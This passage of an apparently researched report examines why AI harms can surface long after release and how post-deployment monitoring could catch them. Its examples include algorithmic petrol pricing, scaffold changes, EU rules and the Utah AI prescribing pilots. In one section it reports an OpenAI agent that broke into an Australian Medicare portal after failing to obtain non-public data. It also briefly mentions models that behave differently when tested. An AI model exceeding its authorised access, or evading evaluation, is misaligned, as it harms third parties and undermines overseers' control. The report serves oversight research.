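| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right, which a user often cannot do. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. But on a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

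A tester with a bigger budget could have found these abilities on the day of release, so any delay in finding them is a detection lag. The fig tree is a better comparison when an ability depends on a tool that does not exist yet. No test at release can then show what the model will do with that tool, although a tester may be able to guess.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that safety rules overlook this second kind of change. A coding agent consists of a model and a "scaffold", the surrounding software, which includes its tools, tests and prompts. Companies test models with good scaffolds, but they schedule new tests around further training. If someone rewrites the scaffold between those tests, the result may go unexamined. The agent might even change the scaffold itself, for instance by writing a testing script that lets it check changes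 it could not check before.

Their argument is partly mathematical. Suppose an agent revises its work repeatedly, and each revision *t* raises the quality by η*ₜ* on a scale that ends at 1. If the quality starts at *V*₀, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀

An agent that starts at 0.6 can therefore gain at most 0.4, and its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. But the formula doesn't determine when the gains occur. An agent could barely improve for 50 rounds and then gain 0.3 after someone adds a tool. An auditor who watched only the first 50 rounds might wrongly conclude that the agent had reached its limit.

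Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test whether this happens, but they propose an experiment in which researchers would keep the model fixed and add scaffold features one at a time. In their data from 401 real coding sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one revision to the next, with no sign of a late surge.

All this work concerns abilities and documents no harms. Two problems with ChatGPT come closer to documented harms. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering and too quick to agree with users. This problem began with a change to the system and surfaced almost immediately. In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is closer to a detection lag, since people could have long conversations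 from the start but a test made of short ones would miss the problem.

### When both petrol stations use an algorithm

The best evidence of a long delay comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available in 2017. Economists had worried that such software might learn to keep prices high without the owners agreeing to it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this with price data for every German station from January 2016 to December 2018.

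There is no public list of the stations that use the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its prices, by how much, and how soon after a rival did. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make the software cheaper for its stations, but its decision should not depend on conditions at any single station.

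They then compared postcodes with exactly two stations. Where neither station had adopted, the average margin (the pump price minus the wholesale price) was 8.4 cents per litre. The margin did not change significantly if one station adopted, but it rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, if both did. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern for areas with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023) put that increase at almost 40% in a summary of the research.

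A station owner who tried the software while the rival set prices by hand would therefore have found no effect on margins. Even after both adopted, the effect took time to appear, according to the 2021 version:

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
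| More than 12 months | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins started to rise only after about a year. The estimates also fit a gradual rise that began in the first months, because the last interval is very wide. It is wide partly because the data end in 2018, so only early adopters had used the software for more than a year. The evidence therefore supports a slow build-up better than a sudden change at 12 months.

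If the programs had to learn, one would expect a slow build-up. In a simulation that Assad and colleagues cite, the profits of two learning programs barely changed for more than 500,000 rounds of pricing. That is about 11 months at one round a minute, or almost three years at one every three minutes. If the software had simply been bad at competing, margins should have been high at first and fallen as it improved.

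The stations' behaviour also fits this explanation. Where both had adopted pricing programs, a station became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase. A price cut wins few customers if the rival follows within minutes, so the programs could learn that cutting prices is unprofitable. But the method may account for some of the 18 points, because Assad and colleagues identified adopters partly by their fast reactions. They also could not observe which programs the stations used, and they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

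Other pricing software may affect prices much faster. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. According to a news story republished by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the complaint described a landlord who raised rents after using the software for a week, and by 25% within a year. The allegation concerned a single landlord, and the department agreed to settle the case in 2025.

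The need for both stations to adopt resembles an Allee threshold, because a lone adopter has no effect on margins. It also means the harm can grow faster than use of the software. If a share *a* of all stations adopts at random, both stations will have adopted in a share *a*² of two-station markets, and all three in *a*³ of three-station markets.

| Stations that have adopted | Two-station markets affected | Three-station markets affected |
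|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |

If stations adopted the software at random, tripling adoption from 10% to 30% would increase the number of affected two-station markets ninefold. Real adoption is not random, because brands encourage it, but the harm would still lag behind the use. An important difference from ecology is that an Allee effect slows the growth of the population itself, whereas nothing here stops more stations from buying the software while it is still harmless.

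### The same risk in more conversations

A harm can also surface late when only the amount of use changes. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious harm in one of every 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing no case follows the same formula as the chance of empty nets in Lake Mendota.

| Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% |
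| 30 million | 3 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically zero |

If a harm occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations before release would almost certainly miss it. If people hold a million conversations in the first month and use grows by 20% a month, the total reaches 10 million after about six months, so the first case is likely to appear around then. The total reaches a billion after about 29 months, by which time there should have been about 100 cases, 89 of them in the last year.

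If a chatbot's risk per conversation has been the same since the first day, cases of harm can still surge as more people use it. This closely resembles the inherent lag of a growing plant population. Anyone who plotted the cases without accounting for the growth in use might look for a recent change in the chatbot to explain the surge.

The risk per conversation may change as use grows. The first users of a new product are often enthusiasts, and later ones may include more children or people in distress. Growth in use can therefore also change the surroundings in which a system operates, and the two effects multiply. If the number of conversations rises tenfold and the risk per conversation triples, there will be 30 times as many cases.

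### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that most AI systems do not reproduce. A plant population can grow without anyone's help, but a chatbot gains users because people choose it, and the company running it can limit how many it has. Unlike a population, an AI harm also has no expected growth rate, so calling its quiet period "prolonged" means only that some later condition ended it.

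It should also be easier to find out what that condition was. An engineer who has kept an old version of a model can give both versions the same requests and compare the answers, whereas an ecologist cannot rerun the summer of 2009 in Lake Mendota with a warmer July. The owners of an AI system also usually make changes deliberately and can record them, so they depend less on coincidences in timing. In Poland, for example, the researchers knew the exact date on which each centre had installed the tool.

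But these records have limits. The German researchers had to infer from prices when each station had adopted the software. The software's own records might also have looked normal, since the harm came from two programs reacting to each other. In the Polish centres, the possible loss of skill affected only examinations in which the tool was off. Logs of an AI system are much more useful for detecting harms that happen within a conversation or task than harms that happen outside it.

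A company or hospital can also withdraw a system it hosts. Michigan's pause and OpenAI's reversal of its update each took a single decision, whereas nobody has found a way to control the spiny water flea. But switching off a system does not always undo its effects. The Norwegian results suggest that doctors' skills recover or never declined, while nobody has measured whether German petrol prices would fall if both stations stopped using their software.

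The delays are shorter too than those in the herbarium records, where the median lag was 34 years. The sepsis alerts increased within three weeks of the trigger, the Polish doctors' detection rate fell within about three months, and the petrol margins took up to a year or more to rise. Part of this difference is real, because software can spread and change much faster than plants. But chatbots have not been in wide use long enough for researchers to observe a 30-year lag, and the German data covered only three years, too short a period to reveal a five-year delay.

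These cases are also a poor guide to how often AI harms surface late. Like the triggers listed in ecology, they were included because something changed and somebody measured it. Nobody has counted the AI systems that people used for years in changing conditions without any new harm.

### Open-weight copies and misusers who adapt

The comparison fits open-weight models better, because their developers cannot recall the copies. A copy can sit on a private computer for years, somewhat like a seed in the soil, until its owner connects it to a tool that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

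Such changes are cheap compared with building a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. The further training for a typical enhancement cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, which would be $500,000 and $5,000 for a model as expensive as GPT-4. Many more people can therefore enhance a powerful model than train one, and the developer may never learn of the result.

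*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially because a model's abilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and interactions with other systems. This applies to hosted models too, but a company that hosts a model can at least look for new kinds of use.

A buried seed that germinates after 20 years may still produce a vigorous plant, but a stored copy of a 20-year-old model will probably be far weaker than newer models. The old copy adds little danger if criminals can easily obtain a better model. The risk is greatest while an open-weight model is still among the best available, or if later models have stronger safeguards that make the old one more attractive.

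People who try to misuse a model also adapt, and this is the closest parallel to natural selection. They try many approaches, keep those that work and pass them on. Suppose each attempt to get around a safeguard has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Ten people who each make 100 attempts a day would need about 1,000 days on average to find a method, while ten thousand people working at the same rate would need about one day. The wait for a new mutation depends on population size in the same way.

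A useful gene variant can take hundreds of generations to become common, but anyone can copy a successful method of misusing an AI system the day it is published. Attempts at misuse are also less random than mutations, since people learn from failure and can use other AI systems to search for weaknesses. The quiet period before such misuse may therefore be long and end abruptly.

A company that hosts its model can see many of the failed attempts to get past a safeguard and strengthen the safeguard before one succeeds, but people can make all their attempts on an open-weight model in private. Even if the developer learns of a successful method and releases a corrected model, the method will still work on the copies people already have.

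## What can present monitoring of deployed AI see?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with private copies. Hosted systems leave more records, but these are spread across several organisations that rarely share them. Present monitoring therefore works best for known problems that show up in one company's logs. It is much weaker for harms that appear outside the system. Few rules require a company to reassess a system just because the conditions around it have changed.

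### Who holds which information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the information about deployed AI into three kinds:

- Model integration and usage: which applications and industries use a model, and how heavily.
- Application usage: what people do with a particular application, according to its logs and their feedback.
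- Impacts and incidents: what happens to people as a result, according to incident reports, surveys and statistics such as employment rates.

Nobody has all three. The table shows roughly how the information is divided.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, and the use of products it runs itself | How other companies' applications use the model |
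| Model host, which runs the model on its servers | The number of requests and, within privacy limits, their content | What people do with the answers |
| Business that builds or deploys an application | Its own users' activity and complaints | The same problem at other businesses |
| User | Their own results | Whether other people had the same experience |
| Regulator | Surveys, news and whatever companies report | Most usage data |

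One company can have several roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and provides the application, so it can compare its test results with its logs. If another business builds an application on a hosted model, that business receives its users' data and the host processes it. Stein and colleagues point out that customers often expect privacy from the host, although the host may still analyse anonymised data for safety.

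When an open-weight model runs on rented servers, the host could monitor it. If someone runs the model on their own hardware, the only usage records are on that person's machine. Employers can also miss some of their staff's AI use, because staff sometimes use personal accounts.

Dividing the data can hide a harm that would be obvious if the data were combined. Suppose 50 firms screen job applicants with the same model, which rejects 50% of men and 53% of equally qualified women. If each firm has 200 applicants of each sex, chance typically produces a difference of about 5 percentage points, so no firm can reliably detect the 3-point gap. Someone with all 50 firms' results would have data on 10,000 applicants of each sex. The typical chance difference would then be only 0.7 points, making the gap easy to detect.

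Stein and colleagues recommend that governments ask companies for basic figures, including the number of users, the volume of requests and how often applications use tools such as a web browser. Regulators could then judge reports of harm relative to the volume of requests, a measure of exposure.

### How NIST mapped the gaps

In March 2026, NIST published a report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, that explains in more detail why monitoring is difficult. They started with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 US government specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for NIST's AI Consortium, with 157 people. (They give the total attendance as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216.) They then expanded the collection to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

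The result is a useful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is or test any monitoring method. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it leaves out the past year and a half of work in a fast-moving field.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Main question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check it against may arrive late or never |
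| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Researchers know little about how people change as they use it |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may hide its behaviour from observers |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
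| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A harm may be too small to notice in any one person |

Functionality monitoring could have picked up the jump in sepsis alerts during COVID-19, and human factors monitoring would cover a loss of skill among doctors. The German petrol prices are harder to classify, because Rao and colleagues limit their report to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and exclude wider economic trends. They also exclude measuring adoption, although the effect on petrol margins depended on how many neighbouring stations had adopted the software.

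Tests before release cannot replace any of this monitoring, partly because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during one.

### Early signs and late answers

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. Engineers can often detect a change in the inputs quickly by comparing recent inputs with those from before release. To find out whether the system is making more mistakes, they also need the correct answers, called ground truth. Rao and colleagues cite research that found ground truth is often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

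For example, suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read scans that include 200 tumours a year, and the tool misses 5% of them. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and the tool starts missing 10%. Engineers could notice on the first day that the images look different, but that would be an ambiguous warning. If missed tumours come to light only when patients develop symptoms a year later, the first evidence of worse performance would take a year to appear. Over the next six months, the hospital would find about 10 missed tumours instead of the expected five. Chance alone would produce such an excess about 3% of the time, so the hospital would have fairly good evidence 18 months after the change.

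Some harms require even longer observation. Workshop participants said certain aspects of performance show up only in long-term tracking, which needs extra logging and funding. Privacy is another obstacle, since logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

How often to monitor is an open question, and participants asked whether to do it on a fixed schedule or after particular events. One paper in the review raises the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and whether evaluations should stop once more powerful models are in use. Stopping then would be risky for an open-weight model, because people may keep using old copies.

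When evaluations follow a fixed schedule, a problem that begins at a random time will be present for half the interval between evaluations, on average, before the next one takes place. With quarterly evaluations that is about six and a half weeks, even if the evaluators never miss anything, which is more than twice as long as the three weeks the surge in sepsis alerts took.

The report lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier. One participant said that people can retrain a model to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organisations do not monitor for this. Even a developer that wants to review how people use its model needs continuing resources, and there may be no central organisation to ask.

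### What incident reports miss

Incident databases can contain harms that never appear in a company's logs, since journalists or members of the public may notice them first. But Rao and colleagues found that incident monitoring currently relies heavily on news coverage and that each database has its own criteria. Companies also have little incentive to report their own incidents. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore partly reflect more press interest, just as a rise in herbarium specimens may reflect more collecting.

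Harm is also reported only if somebody notices it. Even if German drivers had paid the full rise in petrol margins, a 50-litre tank would have cost only €1.60 more. Drivers would have had no reason to connect that increase with an algorithm, so nobody would have filed a report.

Participants also warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easiest to get, which for a company usually means its own logs.

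### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal. It obtained public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI later told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

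| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

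The detection lag was up to 54 days. OpenAI presumably had a record of the agent's actions from the start, but its security team found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Until then the evidence went unexamined, like the stored 2008 sample from Lake Mendota.

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the Australians. It wrote to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for about a day and a half. Most of the later delay was within the Australian government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

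The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this was not strictly a failure of post-deployment monitoring. For a deployed agent, the delay might be longer because privacy commitments could make its logs harder to search, or shorter because a customer might notice the problem first. A single case also cannot show how long such delays usually last, and the detection lag is unknown for any breaches the review missed.

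### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers (usually the companies that developed the systems) to monitor AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

The start date of this duty is less clear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements for those systems. Both now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

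The amendment did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, therefore lists the duty as having applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. But a provider has little to check until the postponed requirements apply. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

One reason for the postponement was that technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards for high-risk AI in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

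The triggers for a new assessment matter for latent risks. The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Providers must also keep their risk management up to date and evaluate new risks that appear in their monitoring data. A change in the people or conditions around a system does not by itself trigger either duty, so if a hospital's patients changed as they did in 2020, the provider would have to reconsider the risk only once the data showed a possible problem.

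The rule for older systems depends even more on design. A high-risk system that is on the market before the postponed requirements apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private firm could buy a recruitment system in 2026 and still use it in 2036, in a very different labour market, without the Act's high-risk rules applying to it. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

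The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what latent risks require. This voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety reports on the most advanced models when they have reason to believe that their case for a model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include access to new tools, more computing power during use and a material change in how people use the model. The companies also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

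These kinds of change could bring out a latent risk, so the Code provides for a new assessment when conditions change. But the company initially decides whether a change is important enough to need one. Complying with the Code also doesn't create a legal presumption that the company has met its obligations. Only compliance with harmonised standards does, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research explains.

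Medical AI in the EU also comes under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers must monitor a device throughout its lifetime and use the results to update their assessment of its benefits and risks. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could greatly affect that assessment. Because manufacturers compare the number of incidents with an expected level, they could detect a harm that nobody had predicted, but only if doctors recognise the incidents and connect them with the device. If doctors became less attentive on days without AI, the figures would probably not show it.

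Deadlines for reporting serious incidents limit delay only after a provider becomes aware of an incident. The AI Act generally allows no more than 15 days from that point, and less for the most serious cases. Such a limit might have shortened the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to email Services Australia, but it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI found the breach.

### What companies have promised to look for

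Companies' own safety frameworks matter more where the law leaves companies to decide what to look for. These frameworks are published policies on how a company will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

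Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already had.

Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on risks chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not define a process for detecting new ones. A company could follow such a framework fully and never look for an effect like the possible loss of skill among doctors. Ziosi and colleagues similarly found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

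Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company that searches for unknown risks without promising to do so would get no credit. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. A different benchmark might have produced higher overall scores, but it would probably change the result on unknown risks less, because most of the frameworks promised almost nothing on that subject. The scores date from 2025 and companies revise their frameworks, although some earlier revisions weakened commitments.

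Frameworks now have some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one, and it must cover models they use only internally, as OpenAI used the agent in the Medicare breach. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Phrases such as "may consider" make a violation harder to prove. Because a company can be fined only for breaking commitments it has made, the fines give it little reason to commit to searching for unknown risks.

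## How should monitoring be designed for risks that are latent at release?

No one has tested a monitoring procedure for latent risks. Rao and colleagues describe best practices for monitoring any deployed AI as at an early stage. The six steps below are a design inferred from the ecological findings.

| Step | Ecological finding behind it |
|---|---|
| List the conditions that release testing did not cover | Florida's figs stayed where people had planted them until their wasp arrived |
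| Name an observable trigger for each condition | Ecologists listed 18 plants to watch as the northeastern US warms, without having to predict a year |
| Reassess the system when a trigger occurs | Fennel thickened on Santa Cruz Island soon after the livestock left, on known dates |
| Divide incident counts by exposure | A rise in herbarium specimens can mean more collecting, not more plants |
| Keep logs that people can search again | Stored samples and lake mud showed that the spiny water flea was present before anyone noticed it |
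| Prepare limits or withdrawal in advance | In simulations of Willapa Bay, early removal of cordgrass took 95% less effort |

These steps are not equally well supported. Dividing by exposure has the strongest support, because it is arithmetic and applies to any count. The first three steps are based on cases that ecologists noticed because something had changed, and the last is based on a simulation of one plant in one bay.

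### From untested conditions to triggers

The list can start with whatever the testers held constant, such as the kind of user, the length of a conversation or the tools connected to the model. Developers can publish it in model cards, which record a model's intended uses and limitations. Many developers already write these, although Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption is uneven.

A trigger is useful only if somebody can observe it. "Doctors come to depend on the tool" is too vague to act on, but a clinic can count the months since each doctor last worked without it. The cases described earlier suggest some others:

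| Untested condition | Observable trigger | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The patients change | The share of patients with a particular infection leaves its usual range | The hospital |
| The model gains an ability from a new tool | Someone adds a tool to the software around the model | The business that built the application |
| Neighbouring competitors use similar pricing software | A second petrol station in the same area buys it | The software's seller |
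| Doctors lose practice | Several months pass without a session in which the tool is off | The clinic |

The developer of the model might see none of these, so contracts would have to require the others to report them.

When a trigger occurs, the evaluators should test the system under the new condition and repeat each test. Rao and colleagues point out that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. If a model fails on a particular request 5% of the time, a single test will miss the failure 95% of the time. The evaluators would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

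Reassessment costs money. A company with 50 triggers, each of which occurs about once every two years, would reassess its system every two weeks on average. It could rerun automated tests after every trigger and save the expensive work, such as a study of real users, for the triggers that could lead to the most harm.

The list will also be incomplete. Someone who knew that the spiny water flea needed cool summers could still have missed the importance of an early spring. Some monitoring therefore has to work without the list, through random checks and scheduled tests.

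### What a clean record in Utah would prove

A pilot in Utah shows how much a staged release can establish. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began to offer an app whose AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is open to adults and covers only treatments applied to the skin. It excludes severe acne, and the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan for reviewing its decisions:

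| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the reviews slightly differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly sampling in the third. To move to the next stage, the system must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state must also approve the move in writing.

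Suppose that physicians review *n* patients and find no errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate *p* is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The bound is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If the 500 patients in the second stage do not include the first 100, the total is 600 and the bound is 0.5%.

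The actual target is looser because it allows some disagreement. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system has reached 95% agreement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Disagreement also measures error only roughly, since a physician may prefer a different cream that works equally well, or may make the same mistake as the system.

These bounds apply only to patients like those the physicians have reviewed. If 25 of the first 500 patients have very dark skin and the physicians find no errors among them, the bound for that group is 11%, not 0.6%. The review could also miss harms that appear in summer. Some common acne treatments that the system might prescribe, such as retinoids, make skin more sensitive to sunlight. If the first two stages take the minimum of 12 weeks, they will end in late December, so the review of every case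 could end before any patient has used these treatments in summer.

The review in the third stage would catch many problems that patients notice, because a physician looks at every reported side effect. It would be less likely to catch errors that nobody notices. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain such errors. A 10% random sample would have only a 41% chance of including at least one.

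An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, seems to have dealt with part of this problem. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, so a good record with one class could not substitute for a record with another. If they found no errors in a class, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes a review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If that count covers all drugs together, physicians may have reviewed very few prescriptions for the rarer ones.

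Nolla Health could apply the same principle to conditions that appear later. For example, physicians could return to reviewing every case for the first 100 patients who use a newly added drug, or who start treatment in early summer. The addition of a drug would be easy to detect if the safety protocol names the permitted treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment to the company's proposal, which includes that protocol. The start of summer requires no amendment, so the plan would have to name it as a trigger. This would fit the agreement, which requires the company to have an effective plan for potential risks as well as identified ones.

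### Choosing which cases to review

A bound of 0.6% may be good enough for acne treatment, which is a fairly low-risk use, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs a much lower one. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, reviewers need to check about 300,000 conversations (3 × 100,000) and find no cases.

Now suppose that the harm occurs only in very long conversations, where a model's safeguards may weaken, and that these make up 1% of the total. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 long conversations, the reviewers still need to read 300,000 of them. Unless they can select the long conversations, they have to read 30 million chosen at random to get that many.

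| Method | Conversations to review | Work at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30 million | 500,000 hours, or about 280 years for one full-time reviewer |
| Targeted sampling | 300,000 | 5,000 hours, or nearly three years |

Targeting is therefore the best answer to the objection that such monitoring costs too much. It saves so much because a computer can measure the length of a conversation exactly. Other conditions, such as a user's distress, are harder to recognise. If half of the conversations that a program selects for distress are mistakes, reviewers need 600,000 conversations. If the program never selects people who express distress indirectly, the review can't show whether they were harmed, even when it finds no harm in the conversations it covers.

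Reviewers also miss some harmful cases. If they recognise only 60% of them, they need 300,000 / 0.6 = 500,000 clean conversations for the same assurance. A language model could do most of the reading, but someone would first have to measure what share of known cases it detects. A review of logs also cannot rule out harm that happens after a conversation ends.

Some of the budget should still go to random checks, since some harms will have triggers that nobody listed. If reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen conversations each month, the monthly sample has an 86% chance of including at least one case of a harm that occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations, but only a 2% chance if the harm occurs in one of every 100,000. Random checks can reveal a fairly common problem that nobody expected, but a rare one will probably surface first through a complaint.

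### Logs that people can search again

When someone discovers a new kind of harm, investigators can check old logs for earlier cases. Each log also needs to record the conditions, including the model version, the tools the model could use and the instructions it had received. Without these details, investigators would struggle to work out what had triggered the cases they found.

Keeping everything puts users' privacy at risk, because the logs of a medical app or a chatbot contain some of the most private things people write. One compromise is to delete most of the text after a few months, but keep the text of a random 1% of conversations and the conditions for all of them. Out of 30 million conversations, this would keep the text of 300,000, including about 3,000 long ones. If investigators later search those 3,000 for a newly discovered harm and find none, they can rule out a rate above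 about one in 1,000 long conversations. That limit is a hundred times weaker than the one in the last example, but much better than having no record.

Removing names protects people but can make delayed harm harder to trace. Under the Utah agreement, Nolla Health must de-identify individual patients' data before giving it to auditors for external validation. If a patient's skin is damaged a year later, an auditor may be unable to find the prescription that caused it. Nolla Health could instead replace each name with a code and let a separate organisation keep the key, for use only in investigating reported harm.

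Companies also have to search the logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, but this took up to 54 days. A company could search its logs again whenever it learns of a new kind of harm, including from another company's incident report.

### Detecting a change in incident reports

Most companies will also receive complaints and incident reports. Suppose a company normally gets two reports a week of a certain harm from its chatbot, and use is steady. If the risk doubles, the average rises to four. But even when the risk hasn't changed, some weeks will have four or five reports by chance, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate.

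The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a single week's count reaches some limit. Lowering the limit detects a real change sooner but produces more false alarms. A better rule is to keep a running total, called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each week, the company adds the number of reports to the total and subtracts three, which is halfway between the normal average and the average it wants to detect. The company resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches five.

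Suppose that four successive weeks have 4, 5, 3 and 5 reports. The total goes from 0 to 1, 3, 3 and then 5, which sets off the alarm, although no single week was extraordinary. If the reports follow a Poisson distribution, the rules compare as follows:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more reports in a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
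| 6 or more | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 7 or more | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| 8 or more | 912 weeks | 19.6 weeks |
| Running total reaches 5 | About 190 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

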